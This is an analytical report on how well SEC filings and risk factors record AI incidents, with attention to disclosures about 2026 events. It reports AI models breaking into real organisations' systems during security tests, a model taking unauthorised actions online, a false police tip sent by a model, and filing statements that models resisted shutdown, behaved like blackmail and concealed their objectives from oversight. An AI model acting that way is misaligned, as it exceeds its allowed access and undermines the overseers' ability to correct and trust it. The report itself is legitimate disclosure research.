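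An AI version might also attract fewer reports. Limited immunity is valuable to pilots because they could lose their licence for breaking a rule. AI engineers usually have no licence to lose, and are more likely to worry about being fired or sued for revealing company secrets. Immunity from government penalties alone would give them little protection from either.

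## Do risk factors match the incidents that companies actually have?

Risk factors match companies' actual incidents loosely at best. Researchers have studied data breaches longest, and they find that the wording of a company's cybersecurity warnings gives some indication of whether hackers will breach it later. But the warnings are a poor guide to which companies have already had a breach, and companies seem not to disclose the worst attacks. Several studies have counted the companies that warn about AI, but none measured how many of the warnings describe something that happened.

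### Do cybersecurity warnings predict breaches?

Wang, Rees and Kannan (2009), in *The Association between the Disclosure and the Realization of Information Security Risk*, searched newspapers and technology news sites for breaches announced between 1997 and 2008, and found 101 at 62 public companies. For each breach, they collected any risk factors about information security from the company's last annual report before it. They then chose 62 companies at random from those with no announced breach, and took the security risk factors from one randomly chosen report by each. They used only one report per company because companies tend to add new risk factors to their old ones, so several years' reports would have repeated the same text.

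The sample contained 77 risk factors, 43 from breached companies and 34 from the others. Some of the breached companies had published no security warning.

Software sorted the 77 risk factors into groups with similar vocabulary. A decision tree, a simple model that sorts cases into branches, then used the groups to predict whether each risk factor came from a breached company. Its predictions were right about 77% of the time. On average, it correctly classified 28 of 35 risk factors from breached companies and 20 of 27 from the others. Predicting "breached" every time would have been right 56% of the time.

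The most useful clue to whether a company would later have a breach was whether it described taking any action. Words such as "implement" and "prevent" were typical of companies that had no later breach, while the breached companies mostly listed things that could go wrong. In the journal version of the study, Wang, Kannan and Ulmer (2013) report the same accuracy and conclude that warnings with "risk-mitigation themes" were less likely to precede a breach. This may be because companies that take precautions tend to mention them.

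Wang and colleagues also checked whether each breach matched a risk the company had described. Share prices fell about five percentage points further after breaches that matched than after those that didn't. Investors had apparently not taken much notice of the warnings when they first read them.

The sample is small, and the researchers chose the number of groups that gave the fewest errors, which probably makes the result look better than it is. They also used only breaches that had made the news. Large companies get more press coverage, and later research found that they tend to write cybersecurity warnings differently, so the model may partly be identifying large companies.

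*Cybersecurity Risk* (Florackis, Louca and colleagues, 2020) used a much larger sample of 35,308 annual reports from 5,534 companies, covering 2007 to 2018. The researchers selected breaches from a list by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a non-profit, keeping only those in which an outsider hacked in and obtained personal information. They found 175 such attacks on companies with cybersecurity warnings, and classed the 69 that major news outlets covered as "major".

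Their software extracted the sentences about cybersecurity from each company's risk factors and compared their vocabulary with what the recent victims of major attacks had written before the attacks. Companies with more similar wording got higher scores. Walgreens Boots Alliance, the pharmacy group, had the highest score, and the timber company Weyerhaeuser had the lowest. Weyerhaeuser had written that it and its service providers used adequate security measures, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding about precautions.

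A study that Florackis and colleagues published in the *Review of Financial Studies* in 2023 is the best evidence that risk factors contain real information about danger. Companies with a score one standard deviation higher were 92.7% more likely to suffer a cyberattack in the following year, after the researchers controlled for industry, company size, previous attacks and other factors. The score also predicted the less prominent attacks, whose victims had not been used to construct it.

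Even so, neither method could identify the victims. The 175 attacks amount to about one per 200 annual reports, so a 92.7% increase raises the probability of an attack from roughly 0.5% to just under 1%. The decision tree would do little better outside its own sample, which was half victims by design. Suppose it were equally accurate among 1,000 ordinary companies, and hackers breached five of them. It would flag four of the five, but also about 258 of the other 995, so only 1.5% of the flagged companies would be victims.

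Both studies also used warnings that companies wrote before the attack, so those passages couldn't have described it. Neither study reports how many passages described earlier attacks, though Florackis and colleagues give one example, in which Walgreens had acknowledged past threats to its data and systems.

Breach researchers can check companies' warnings against outside evidence. In *Do Financial Markets Understand Cybersecurity*, Liu and Makridis scanned companies' networks for weaknesses much as a hacker would. The scans predicted breaches, as the wording of risk factors does. But shares in companies with more exposed networks underperformed by 0.33% a month, while Florackis and colleagues found that companies with riskier wording outperformed, so the two measures seem to capture different things.

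### Which attacks do companies keep quiet?

All these studies depend on breaches becoming public. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, tried to learn about the ones that companies would have preferred to hide. They collected attacks from 2010 to 2015 and separated those that companies had disclosed themselves from those that companies had withheld until someone else discovered them. Customers whose data had been stolen revealed some of the withheld attacks, and hackers revealed others.

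When a company disclosed an attack immediately, its shares fell by an average of 0.72% over the next month. When an outsider discovered an attack that the company had withheld, the shares fell by 3.56%. The researchers conclude that companies disclose the milder attacks and withhold the more severe ones.

Some of the larger fall may have been a punishment for hiding the attack, so the researchers also compared the companies' own estimates of the damage and a severity index based on the type of data, the number of records and the source of the breach. The withheld attacks were worse on both measures. It is harder to rule out that the sample is skewed toward severe attacks, which are probably easier for outsiders to discover. The hidden attacks that nobody found may have been milder than the ones in the sample.

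The researchers also estimated that managers disclosed an attack only once investors already thought there was about a 40% chance that one had happened. The reasoning is that investors who suspect an attack mark down the share price of a company that stays silent. If they have marked it down by 1%, a manager can raise the price by disclosing an attack that would cost the company 0.5% of its value, but does better to say nothing about one that would cost it 4%.

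The companies that withheld attacks had fewer analysts following them, weaker governance and a lower risk of lawsuits. The cost model predicts this, because such companies expect to lose less by staying silent. If AI incidents follow the same pattern, a record built from what companies choose to disclose would contain too many minor incidents and too few serious ones, and its gaps would be largest among companies that few people watch.

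The number of unreported attacks is less certain. Amir, Levi and Livne compare the 300 or so attacks that public companies disclosed over the period with the telecoms company Verizon's estimate of more than 20,000 breaches. But Verizon's figure covers the whole US private sector, including companies with no shareholders to inform, so it is weak evidence of how much public companies withheld.

In related work on insider trading, Amir, Levi and Livne found that managers traded their company's shares unusually heavily in the month after learning of an attack that they then withheld. They did so less when state law clearly required the company to report the attack than when disclosure depended on their own judgement, so clear duties seem to change managers' behaviour.

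### A separate duty to report cyber incidents

The SEC has since created a duty of this kind for cybersecurity. Companies had already been warning about cybersecurity for years, and Florackis and colleagues found such warnings in the risk factors of about 90% of companies by 2018. When warnings are this common, a reader can't learn much from seeing one.

When most companies warn about hacking, a warning is weak evidence that a company has been attacked. If hackers attack a fraction b of companies and a fraction s of companies have a warning, the chance that a company with a warning has been attacked is at most b/s, and it equals b/s only if every attacked company has a warning. With s at 90%, a company with a warning is therefore at most 1.11 times as likely to have been attacked as the average company.

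Since December 2023, a company that judges a cybersecurity incident to be material has had to disclose it within four business days, according to Weil's *SEC Cybersecurity Incident Disclosure Requirements Begin*. The disclosure goes under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, which companies use to report important events between their regular reports. Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident* explains that the company must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely impact. These details are close to what an incident record needs, though they don't include the person or group responsible.

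The four days begin when the company decides that the incident is material, which may be well after it discovers the attack. The company can also amend the report later. River Financial Corporation, for example, filed a report on 25 June 2026 and amended it three times, according to the guide *Cybersecurity Incidents*.

Companies have used Item 1.05 less than many people expected. *Cyber Disclosure* (2025), citing figures from the law firm Debevoise, counted 26 companies that had used it by February 2025. Bloomberg Law's *2024’s SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) found that companies reported quickly but gave only the bare minimum of detail. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) was slightly more positive, noting that recent reports contained more information.

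At first, some companies used Item 1.05 for incidents they had not judged material. In May 2024, SEC staff asked companies to use it only for material incidents and to report others under Item 8.01, a voluntary category for "other events". The staff also reminded companies to consider harm to their reputation, customer relationships and competitiveness, as well as financial effects, according to Debevoise (2025). Many companies then switched to Item 8.01. Of the 41 companies that Greenberg Traurig found reporting cyber incidents between April 2024 and early 2025, 26 used Item 8.01 and 15 used Item 1.05.

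The gap has since widened. ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026) reports that Debevoise's count in May 2026 was 29 companies under the mandatory Item 1.05 and 50 under the voluntary Item 8.01. Most of the voluntarily reported incidents were never found to be material. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025) analysed Item 1.05 reports from 54 companies, nearly twice Debevoise's figure, even though its analysis came several months earlier. On either count, only about one or two companies a month used Item 1.05, out of the roughly 7,000 that file annual reports.

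A reader can search Form 8-K for two item numbers and get a list of the companies that hackers attacked in 2025, with dates, but could not compile that list from thousands of cybersecurity risk factors. The 8-K rule still requires companies to report only material incidents, though, and companies still decide for themselves which incidents are material. More than half of the reports on Debevoise's list were voluntary, and companies sometimes made them because the news was already out.

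Item 1.05 has no equivalent for AI. It applies when someone compromises a company's information systems, so it could cover a hacker who uses an AI tool to steal data. It wouldn't normally cover the invented prescription tool from earlier, because that tool misread 340 doses without anyone breaking into a system. For failures like that, a reader still depends mainly on the risk factors.

### How many companies warn about AI?

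The largest count is still by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, who searched for terms such as "machine learning", "chatbot" and "deepfake". They found over 110,000 matches in about 50,700 different sentences, and 91% of the matches were in either the risk factors or the description of the business.

Their hand check found that nearly all the matches were about AI, but it couldn't measure how many relevant passages the search had missed. The search terms didn't include "self-driving", "autonomous vehicle" or "algorithm". A company could describe a fatal crash by its self-driving car in detail and still not be counted unless it also used one of the search terms. Incidents involving older or more specialised kinds of AI are probably the most likely to be missed.

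AI warnings are more common among large companies. The Conference Board, a business research group, counted the S&P 500 companies that disclosed AI as a risk, and National Law Review's *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (2025) breaks down the 2025 figure by type of risk. Companies most often mentioned damage to their reputation (38% of companies), followed by cybersecurity (20%). In the reputational warnings, 45 companies said AI projects might not deliver what they had promised, and 42 cited AI that deals directly with consumers.

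In Bloomberg Law's *SEC’s 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* (2026), two consultants at the Brattle Group counted S&P 500 companies that used any AI term anywhere in the 10-K. They also found that until 2022 companies mostly mentioned AI when describing their business, but by 2024 most of the discussion was in the risk factors.

| Source | Companies | What it counted | Earlier figure | Later figure |
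|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues | About 7,000 a year | AI terms in risk factors | 4% for 2020 | 43% for 2024 |
| Conference Board, reported by National Law Review | S&P 500 | AI disclosed as a risk | 12% in 2023 | 72% in 2025 |
| Bloomberg Law | S&P 500 | AI terms anywhere in the 10-K | 55 companies for 2019 | 444 companies for 2024 |

Reviews of the 2026 filing season have described AI risk factors more than counted them. Bundschuh and Fassbach, an insurance broker and a lawyer, read the reports of 26 large companies for the 2025 financial year. They found AI warnings in every industry they looked at. Carmakers warned about liability for autonomous systems, banks about credit scoring and fraud detection, and drug companies about reliance on unproven algorithms. Bundschuh and Fassbach chose well-known companies and give no percentage, so their findings can't extend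 the series in the table.

As more companies add warnings, each warning becomes weaker evidence of an incident. For 2020, 4% of companies mentioned AI risk, so a company that did could have been at most 25 times as likely as the average company to have had an AI incident. For 2024, 43% mentioned it, which lowers the limit to 2.3 times. For S&P 500 companies in 2025, the limit is about 1.4 times. These limits assume that every company with an incident mentioned AI risk. Some don't mention AI at all, so the true figures are lower.

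### What do the AI warnings describe?

Whether a filing contains a warning is a crude measure, and the cybersecurity research suggests that the wording can still be informative once nearly every company includes one. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues closely read the AI passages in reports for 2024 from 50 companies: 20 chosen at random, the 10 largest US technology companies, and 20 that had mentioned AI in their risk factors for the first time that year without mentioning it in their business description. They analysed 444 of the 495 sentences about AI in these reports, leaving out headings and vague remarks such as "we use AI".

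Two of the researchers independently labelled each sentence as describing a legal, competitive, reputational or societal risk, or more than one of these. They agreed on 82% to 95.5% of the labels, depending on the category, and settled the rest by discussion. For the societal risks, they added more specific labels from a list of AI dangers compiled at MIT.

The average report had 11 sentences about legal risks, such as the cost of complying with new laws, and 8 about competition. It had only 5 about societal risks. That category includes discrimination, misuse and system failures, so it is the most likely to contain an AI incident. Technology companies wrote more about every type of risk, averaging 17 sentences on legal risks and 8 on societal ones.

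The researchers found no sentences about AI putting people out of work, AI systems with dangerous capabilities, or risks from several AI systems interacting. Investors in most of the 50 companies probably had little reason to ask about dangerous capabilities, but the omission would matter more for the companies that develop the most capable models.

Companies in all three groups relied on boilerplate. Meta wrote that there was "no assurance that the usage of AI will enhance our products". The large technology companies tended to attribute societal risks to other people, such as those who might misuse their models, and rarely to their own decisions as developers. A few companies were more specific. Blackstone Infrastructure Strategies, an investment fund, acknowledged that neither its sponsor nor the companies it invests in could fully validate how AI tools turn inputs into outputs, though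 this describes a limitation rather than an event.

The researchers say they had no systematic way to measure boilerplate, so how generic the warnings are remains a matter of judgement. The sample was also small, at 50 companies, and the technology giants supplied 42% of the sentences.

They also didn't label sentences by whether the harm had already happened, so their results don't show how many of the 444 describe an actual incident. The Conference Board's categories, the Brattle consultants' word counts and Bundschuh and Fassbach's themes don't provide that number either. Two people could easily get it by rereading the 444 sentences and marking each as hypothetical, as admitting that something had happened, or as naming a particular event. The Autonomy Institute's marked-up extracts would allow a similar check on the S&P 500.

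### Why has the number of AI warnings risen?

Warnings about AI may be increasing because AI is causing more harm, because more companies are using it, or because companies are copying each other's warnings. These causes can operate together, and a count of warnings doesn't separate them. However, the figures from Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much of the rise comes from more companies using AI.

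Suppose we count a company as a meaningful user of AI if its business description mentions AI. For 2024, 43% of companies mentioned AI in their risk factors, 26% only there and 17% in their business description as well. Another 7% mentioned it only in the business description, so 24% of companies count as users. Of these users, 71% (17/24) warned about AI in their risk factors, as did 34% (26/76) of the other companies.

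For 2020, about 12% of companies counted as users. If users and non-users had warned at the same rates as for 2024, 0.12 × 71% + 0.88 × 34%, or about 39%, of companies would have had a warning. The actual share was 4%. The share then rose by 39 percentage points, and the doubling in the number of users accounts for only about 4 of them. The rest came from both users and non-users becoming much more likely to warn.

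This estimate probably understates the effect of AI use. A company may screen job applicants with an AI tool without mentioning it in its business description, and the systems that companies used in 2024 were more capable than those of 2020. But even a generous allowance for both would leave most of the rise unexplained.

An increase in harm could explain some of the remainder, including at companies that don't use AI. Of the 20 companies in the close reading that had never described AI as part of their business, 12 warned about dangers such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. Baker Hughes, an energy technology company in the random group, expected attacks to increase in "frequency and magnitude" as hackers adopted better tools. Such warnings may be reasonable, since other people's AI can harm a company that has none, but they aren't evidence that the company's own AI has failed.

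There is also good reason to suspect that companies copy risk factors. Cooley's *The Most Common AI “Risk Factor” Categories* gives companies a sample sentence for each of seven kinds of AI risk, such as a warning that AI systems "may not perform as expected". The law firm tells companies to adapt the list to their own circumstances, but its introduction points out that over 70% of the S&P 500 already have such warnings. National Law Review notes that companies write risk factors defensively and often compare them with those of their peers.

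Direct evidence of copying is weaker. Nelson and Pritchard found almost no shared wording between different companies, but they compared random pairs and used reports from before 2011. Companies may be copying the idea of an AI warning and wording it themselves. Nobody seems to have compared competitors' AI passages.

Cybersecurity is a precedent for warnings increasing without an increase in harm. Between 2010 and 2012, the share of companies with cybersecurity warnings rose from 39% to 66%, which Florackis and colleagues attribute to guidance on cybersecurity disclosure that the SEC issued in October 2011. Over the same period, the number of successful attacks in their data fell slightly, from 11 to 9. Two years later there were 32 attacks, but by then most companies already had a warning and couldn't add it again.

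The SEC has repeatedly warned companies not to exaggerate what their AI can do. According to the Brattle consultants, it had brought 23 AI-related cases in federal court since 2000, mostly over fraudulent schemes, and only three involved public companies. A company that reads about these cases might add a paragraph on the limits of its AI even if nothing has gone wrong.

Researchers would have to copy the design of the breach studies to find out how much of the rise comes from incidents. They could match each company that had a known AI incident with a similar company that had none, then compare how many in each group added a warning in the next annual report. If 60% of the companies with incidents added a warning and 45% of the others did, incidents would explain at most 15 percentage points of the first group's 60%. The other 45 points would reflect whatever was leading companies in general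 to write about AI that year.

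## What have AI developers told investors about their own incidents?

Anthropic has told investors about some of its incidents, and the ones described in press accounts of its filing were already public. It is less clear what SpaceX, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have told investors about theirs. OpenAI reported one of the first incidents of summer 2026 but has no public filing in which to mention it.

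The filings are easier to test for 2026 than for earlier years, because several developers admitted to failures within a few months of each other. A reader can list the known events and look for each one in the filings. This only tests whether the filings disclosed events that were already public, and it misses any incident a developer hid from everyone.

### What happened in 2026?

The first incident, which probably hurt the most people, took place in late December 2025 and January 2026, when people on the social network X used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of real women and some children into sexualised images. Regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations. Grok had already caused a scandal in July 2025 by posting praise of Hitler. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026, so any disclosure to investors about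 Grok would now come from SpaceX.

In the summer, several developers reported that their models had entered real organisations' computer systems during security tests, which are supposed to give a model a practice target to attack. OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had accessed the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found that three of its models (Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model) had compromised systems belonging to three organisations. A misunderstanding with Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner, had left the test environment connected to the internet.

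Anthropic announced these three incidents on 30 July. That is about one incident per 47,000 runs, so a spot check of 1,000 runs would have had about a 2% chance of finding any.

Even the full review missed a break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January 2026. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search the transcripts, and the search left out a set of runs that also had internet access. The company noticed the omission in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found the break-in in those runs.

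The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a separate case on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model then took a series of unauthorised actions online. The institute says in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted.

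Meta and Google also confirmed break-ins by their AI models. CNN covered Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express covered Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The case became public in October. According to ABC News, Anthropic said the model's instructions forbade logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying things and submitting "anything destructive". None of these clearly rules out sending a tip to the police. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam.

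Anthropic also reported in September that it had blocked attempts to misuse its models. The attempts included research that could have led to biological weapons (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

The Grok images fit the definition of an AI incident most clearly, because they harmed identifiable people. The false tip and the UK test look more like near misses, since neither seems to have hurt anyone, and the blocked weapons research was a near miss at most. The break-ins are harder to classify. Nobody has reported large losses from them, but a break-in does some harm even if the intruder takes nothing, because the company has to investigate and repair its systems.

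### Did Anthropic name the incidents in its prospectus?

The prospectus is the part of a registration statement that a company gives to potential investors. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026) with the SEC on 26 October, after all the events above had become public.

*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) is the best evidence that Anthropic named its break-ins in its prospectus. The article reports that Anthropic disclosed that four of its models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In one incident, the model gained administrator access, changed system settings and accessed an individual's personal information. Anthropic had named three models in July, and the early version of Opus 4.6 would make four, so the prospectus apparently covers the incident that the first review missed.

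Mills paraphrases the disclosure instead of quoting it, so it is unclear whether Anthropic gave dates, named the models or identified the organisations. But the details she reports are far more specific than a warning that AI systems may behave unexpectedly, and a reader could use them to match the disclosure to Anthropic's own blog posts.

The second, older event is a hacking campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. ABC News reports that Anthropic acknowledged that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to try to infiltrate about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic had published an account of the campaign in November 2025. The acknowledgement includes a month, a culprit, a tool and a number of targets, so it is close to the dated risk factor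 that an incident record needs.

It is unclear whether the prospectus covers the other cases. ABC News describes the false police tip in its article about the filing, but doesn't attribute it to the prospectus. Ortutay similarly mentions the blocked weapons research as background. ABC News, Ortutay and Mills don't report that the prospectus covers the UK test. Because these are news articles about a very long document, an event's absence from them is weak evidence that Anthropic left it out.

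A long risk-factor section is not necessarily a sign of candour. Ortutay counts 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page filing, or 28%, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX, or at most 15%. But much of Anthropic's section covers matters other than how its models behave, including the cost of computing power, opposition to data centres, a handful of large customers and a legal fight with the Pentagon. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, points out that companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of risks. The safe harbour also doesn't cover initial public offerings, which gives these companies' lawyers another reason to add warnings.

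Anthropic's accounts of the break-ins differ in a more telling way in how they describe the models' behaviour. In its September assessment, the company judged the behaviour misaligned, meaning not what the developer intended. The models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. According to Mills, Anthropic told investors that it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. Both accounts can be true, but an investor who read only the second would probably think better of the models. Mills may have left out a less flattering sentence, so the difference is a reason to check the prospectus but doesn't prove that Anthropic softened its account.

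### How did Anthropic word the other dangers?

Anthropic admitted that some dangers had already materialised, without describing particular events. It told investors that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", according to ABC News. It also acknowledged, Mills reports, that AI models, including its own, have behaved in ways that resemble blackmail and have tried to resist being shut down. These versions of "has occurred and may recur" protect Anthropic better than saying that such events "could" occur, but readers can't tell from them how often people got past the safeguards.

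Anthropic also wrote that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. In an incident record, this counts as a hazard because it describes what the models can do, not something anyone has done with them.

Anthropic's warnings about its own use of Claude are hypothetical. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. The company warns that misaligned behaviour by these models "could undermine that work", put vulnerabilities into Anthropic's systems or the training of future models, or lead to models operating outside its intended controls.

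That warning covers the incidents that outsiders are least likely to discover. Each break-in affected another organisation, which could in principle have noticed it, and the police had the false tip in their own records. But if a model inserts a flaw into Anthropic's training code, only Anthropic has the evidence. The word "could" isn't evidence either way about whether this has already happened, and Anthropic may have nothing to report.

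Anthropic also told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour. Nolan reports that the company's ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result". Mills adds that models could work faster than human reviewers can check.

This warning affects how we should read every later filing. Suppose ten cases of serious misbehaviour occur each year, and Anthropic detects 80% of them in 2026 but only 40% in 2028. If it disclosed every case it knew about, the reported number would fall from eight to four, and the company would appear to have halved its problems. The January break-in, which Anthropic didn't find until August, suggests that undetected incidents are a practical concern. If Anthropic had been a public company in the spring, it could have filed a 10-Q in May that left out the incident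 without hiding anything it knew.

The insurance warning is about the size of a possible loss. Nolan quotes Anthropic's statement that "no single insurer", and possibly not even the whole industry, may have enough capacity to pay after a catastrophic AI incident. That is useful to investors, but it doesn't show how often Anthropic's models have failed, because the company could have written the same sentence if they never had.

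Some of the warnings concern other companies' failures. Ortutay quotes Anthropic as telling investors that "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI" could damage the whole industry and bring sweeping regulation. If every developer publishes this warning, one company's accident could lead the others to expand their risk factors. Anyone counting AI warnings by developer would then have to separate the company that had the accident from those worried about its consequences.

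In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that Anthropic played down the danger. Even so, Anthropic wrote "have been" about its safeguards, which goes further than the hypothetical warnings that got Alphabet and Facebook into court.

Anthropic has also published a separate risk report that rates the danger of misalignment. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company raised this rating because of "recent incident disclosures" about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic said its arguments probably still supported a "very low" rating and that it had raised the rating to reflect uncertainty. The change shows readers that the incidents affected the company's view of the danger, at least slightly, whereas the statement in a risk factor that misaligned behaviour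 "could" cause harm would read the same before and after the incidents.

### What did SpaceX owe its investors about Grok?

SpaceX filed its registration statement on 20 May, ten weeks before Anthropic's announcement, so the Grok scandals were the only events in this comparison old enough to appear in the filing. The risk factors in SpaceX's *Form S-1* (2026), on pages 26 to 63, must also cover rockets, satellites and Musk's control of the company, so SpaceX had less room for AI than Anthropic did.

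It is unclear whether SpaceX described the sexualised images in those pages. It had good reason to mention at least the investigations. A large fine or a ban on Grok in a major market would be the kind of financial risk Item 105 covers, and omitting that risk could expose SpaceX to claims under Section 11.

Even if a filing mentioned the investigations, readers might learn little about the incident. Suppose SpaceX wrote that regulators in several countries were investigating content that Grok had generated. Investors would learn about the possible cost to the company, but not how many people Grok had been used against, how long the problem lasted or which safeguard had failed. A regulator's findings would be a much better source for those details.

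Anyone who checks the filing should therefore record whether SpaceX acknowledged that Grok had produced such images or only warned that it could, not just whether the word "Grok" appears near the word "investigation". By May it was publicly known that Grok had produced them, so a purely hypothetical warning would have been open to the objection that Alphabet and Facebook faced.

### Did the quarterly reports follow the summer's events?

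Alphabet and Meta each had a regular filing due soon after their models' break-ins became public. Both use the calendar year, so their third-quarter 10-Qs were due by about 9 November. Microsoft's financial year ends on 30 June, so its 10-K was due by late August, about a month after Anthropic's announcement, and its next 10-Q was due in November.

It is unclear whether any of the three companies updated its risk factors to reflect these events, but I expect none did. A 10-Q only has to include material changes to the risk factors, and a break-in during testing, with no reported loss, is a very small event for a company of this size.

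The companies had also already warned investors about AI. Microsoft warned in its annual report for 2018 that AI algorithms may be flawed, and Alphabet warned in its report for the same year that AI products could raise new ethical, technological and legal problems. Warnings that broad can stay unchanged through any number of incidents. Lawyers preparing a 10-Q in autumn 2026 could reasonably conclude that the Gemini break-ins fell under a risk their company had been describing for seven years.

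The Google+ case centered on 10-Qs in which Alphabet said that its risk factors hadn't changed materially. If Alphabet wrote the same thing in its 10-Q after the Gemini break-ins, it was in a much safer position, because newspapers had already reported the break-ins and investors couldn't easily claim that Alphabet had hidden them.

Prompt publicity about an incident may make a company less likely to include it in a filing. Once the press has covered a break-in, leaving it out no longer misleads investors much, and including it mainly reminds customers of it. The filings would then be missing some of the best-known events, so researchers would need press coverage as well.

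Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI and builds OpenAI's models into its own products. Ortutay reports that Anthropic also named Microsoft as one of its important customers. Until OpenAI publishes its own filings, Microsoft's are among the few places where a shareholder might read about OpenAI's failures. But Microsoft has to disclose only what is material to Microsoft. OpenAI models entering Hugging Face's systems would probably not qualify unless Microsoft's customers suffered as a result.

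### How do the events compare with the filings?

The table includes the 2025 hacking campaign because Anthropic mentioned it in its prospectus. "Unsettled" means it is unclear whether the company included the event.

| Event | First disclosed | In a filing? | In what words? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese state-sponsored group uses Claude Code against about 30 targets | Anthropic, November 2025 | Yes, in Anthropic's S-1, according to ABC News | Gives the month, the attackers, the tool and the number of targets |
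| People use Grok to make sexualised images of real people | Press and users of X, around the start of 2026 | Unsettled for SpaceX's S-1 | Unknown |
| OpenAI models access Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI, by 30 July 2026 | OpenAI has no public filing | None |
| Claude models enter real systems in four incidents | Anthropic, 30 July 2026 for three of them and later for the fourth | Yes, in Anthropic's S-1, according to Mills | Unauthorised access by four models, with details of one incident |
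| Claude Mythos 5 takes unauthorised actions in a UK test | UK AI Security Institute, 4 August 2026 | Unsettled for Anthropic's S-1 | Unknown |
| A Meta model enters another company's systems | Press, August 2026 | Unsettled for Meta's 10-Q | Unknown |
| Gemini enters three companies' systems | Press, September 2026 | Unsettled for Alphabet's 10-Q | Unknown |
| Anthropic blocks research that could have led to biological weapons | Anthropic, September 2026 | Unsettled for Anthropic's S-1 | A general warning about "actual or perceived use" of its models for weapons |
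| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends police a false tip | Anthropic and Philadelphia police, October 2026 | Unsettled for Anthropic's S-1 | Unknown |

None of these events became public through a filing, partly because the list starts with events already known from other sources. But several journalists searched Anthropic's risk factors for striking admissions, and ABC News, Ortutay, Mills and Nolan don't report any incident that was new to the public. A new incident in the prospectus would probably have made headlines.

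The filings also came late. Anthropic announced the first three break-ins 88 days before it filed the prospectus, and the January incident was about nine months old by the filing date. A delay like this could also have affected other developers. Anthropic searched its own tests because OpenAI had published what happened at Hugging Face. If OpenAI had held that news for a quarterly report, Anthropic might have kept running tests with an open internet connection for weeks or months.

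Compared with a blog post, a filing mainly adds legal weight. Because of Section 11, Anthropic took a greater legal risk by telling investors that it had found no evidence of its models trying to evade oversight than by making a similar statement on its website. The filing also stays on EDGAR, where researchers can use it to check an account published elsewhere and investigate any differences.

In both confirmed disclosures, Anthropic could also point to an outside cause, in one case a foreign hacking group and in the other a test environment that someone had connected to the internet by mistake. Two cases are far too few to establish a pattern, but it would be worth checking whether developers are slower to tell investors about failures they can't attribute to an outside cause, such as a model misbehaving in ordinary use.

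### Which developers file, and when can we compare them?

Anthropic's prospectus is the only known detailed account of incidents that an AI developer has given investors, and there is no later version to compare it with. SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026 and Anthropic in November. Neither company was listed in 2025, so neither had filed an annual report.

| Developer | Status in early December 2026 | Where its risk factors appear | Next annual report |
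|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Listed in the US since November 2026 | Form S-1 | First 10-K, due by about 31 March 2027 |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Listed in the US since June 2026 | Form S-1, with any material changes in its 10-Qs | First 10-K, due by about 31 March 2027 |
| OpenAI | Private | Nowhere public | None due |
| Alphabet and Meta | Listed in the US for many years | Form 10-K, with any material changes in 10-Qs | 10-K, due by about 1 March 2027 |
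| Microsoft | Listed in the US for many years | Form 10-K, with any material changes in 10-Qs | 10-K, due by late August 2027 |
| Alibaba and Baidu | Listed in the US and Hong Kong | Form 20-F | 20-F, due in 2027 |
| Zhipu and MiniMax | Listed in Hong Kong since January 2026 | Hong Kong prospectuses | Hong Kong annual reports, due in 2027 |

OpenAI could submit a draft registration statement to the SEC for private review, provided it publishes its drafts at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares. Until then, the public could not use the drafts as an incident record. Once published, they would show what the company added or removed during the review.

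The Chinese developers report under two different systems. Alibaba and Baidu file annual reports with the SEC, so anyone can compare their AI warnings from year to year on EDGAR, as with an American company. Zhipu and MiniMax, which specialise in AI models, listed only in Hong Kong. Companies there must describe their principal risks in their annual reports, but those reports aren't on EDGAR and don't follow Item 105. An automated search of SEC filings would miss both companies, and any comparison with American developers would have to allow for the different rules.

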